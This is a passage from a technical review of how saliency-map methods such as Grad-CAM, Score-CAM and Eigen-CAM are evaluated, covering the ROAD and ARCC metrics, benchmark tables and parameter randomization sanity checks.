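Grad-CAM got 0.75 on ResNet-50 in the tests by Poppi and colleagues.

### ROAD and ARCC

Domeniconi and colleagues propose replacing Average Drop in ADCC with ROAD (Remove and Debias), the test in which Karmani and colleagues blended the highest-ranked pixels into their surroundings. The version used here alters 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the pixels, first starting with the least important and then starting with the most important. The score is

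ROAD = average over the four fractions of (confidence without the least important pixels − confidence without the most important pixels)

For example, suppose the confidence is 0.9, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.4 when the least important pixels are removed first, and 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 when the most important are removed first. The differences are 0.6, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.35. Their average, the ROAD score, is about 0.59, and a higher score is better.

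The new combined score, ARCC, is the harmonic mean of coherency, one minus complexity, and ROAD:

ARCC = 3 / ( 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/ROAD )

HalfCAM gives almost all pixels the same rank, so removing pixels in either order damages the image about equally. Its ROAD score is therefore close to zero, which pulls ARCC toward zero. ROAD can also be negative, for instance when a map ranks the pixels backwards, and ARCC's harmonic mean is then meaningless unless the software sets negative values to zero.

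ROAD depends only on the order of the values in a map, while ARCC also depends on the values themselves. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which brightens the weak areas without changing the order. ROAD stayed at 0.71, and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

ARCC correlated best with the correct maps on the shapes, and about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds. Part of its advantage on the shapes may come from their size, because the collection includes very small objects by design and ARCC's complexity term gives small maps higher scores. When an object fills most of the picture, that term could lower the score of a correct map.

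To compare the methods themselves, Domeniconi and colleagues returned to ImageNet, where the correct map is unknown, and computed ARCC (higher is better) on 1,000 images.

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
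| Score-CAM with RefineCAM | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Score-CAM was the best of the ten methods on Swin-Tiny but only eighth on VGG-11. However, these scores are weak evidence of how Score-CAM performs as people normally use it, because Domeniconi and colleagues took the maps from the end of the shallowest stage of each network. Feature maps there have a finer grid, but they mostly show edges and textures. Rao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM localized poorly at every depth except near the last layer, on all seven networks they tested. The class activation maps in the shape experiment also came from the end of the shallowest stage, so the ranking of the metrics might differ for maps from the last layer.

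RefineCAM is meant to make shallow maps usable. It enlarges the maps from the chosen stage and all deeper ones to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel. A pixel stays bright only if all of these stages highlight it, which removes noise but loses any region that one stage missed. RefineCAM improved Score-CAM on all four networks, although only by 0.01 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. On ResNet-18, Score-CAM would need 960 masked passes for the four stages, compared with 64 for the first stage alone.

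### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the parameter randomization test, which compares the map from a trained network with one from a copy with random weights. If the two are nearly the same, the map cannot be explaining what the network learned. Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. A second test retrains the network on shuffled labels and checks whether the maps change.

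Many researchers randomize the layers step by step, starting from the output. They can measure the change in the map with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the pixel rankings in two maps, or with image similarity measures, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes.

Wang and colleagues judged Score-CAM by eye. They randomized VGG-16 from the top layers down, compared Score-CAM's maps with those of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and concluded that all three methods pass. They also compared a VGG-16 with 22.0 percent accuracy to a fine-tuned one with 90.1 percent, and found that the Score-CAM map was more focused for the better network. *Poly-CAM* (2022) also relies on visual inspection. Its maps lost their class specificity soon after the first classifier layer was randomized, and lost more features as the randomization continued toward the input.

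Pictures can show that a map changes, but not how much of the change comes from the head. Numerical randomization results for Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM seem to be scarce. For Eigen-CAM, part of the answer follows from the formula, which uses only activations computed before the head, so randomizing all of the head's weights leaves the map exactly the same.

Eigen-CAM therefore fails any test that randomizes only the head. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses such a test, replacing the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 with random noise. For one method, SplitLRP, the maps before and after the replacement had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00, which the paper treats as a sign of insensitivity. Eigen-CAM's correlation would be exactly 1. If the randomization continues into the convolutional layers, O changes and the map can change too.

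The two-channel network suggests how the other methods would behave. In the table, a random head with small weights replaces the trained linear head, while the feature maps stay the same.

| Method | Trained head: y = m_1 + 5·m_2 | Random head: y = 0.04·m_1 − 0.02·m_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | [2, 1; 0, 5] | [0.08, 0.04; 0, 0] |
| Ablation-CAM | [3, 1.5; 0, 2.5] | [9.6, 4.8; 0, 0] |
| Score-CAM, softmax over logits | [0.61, 0.30; 0, 3.70] | [4.24, 2.12; 0, 1.88] |
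| Eigen-CAM, uncentred | [8, 4; 0, 0] | [8, 4; 0, 0] |

Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM change clearly because a random head gives the channels arbitrary signs. Score-CAM also changes, but its weights become almost equal (0.53 and 0.47) because the scores of the masked images hardly differ. Its map is then close to a plain average of the feature maps, which may still outline the object. If the software applies the softmax across channels to probabilities, the trained network's map is also fairly close to a plain average. The maps from the trained and random heads could then look much alike, and Score-CAM might do badly on a numerical test that randomizes only the head. Wang and colleagues' pictures do not rule this out, because randomizing the convolutional layers changes every feature map.

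Passing a randomization test is weak evidence, because a map of random noise that changed with the weights would also pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* uses randomization only as a complementary check, citing known shortcomings of tests that start from the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM passes the original tests, yet it highlighted the dead zone in their network.
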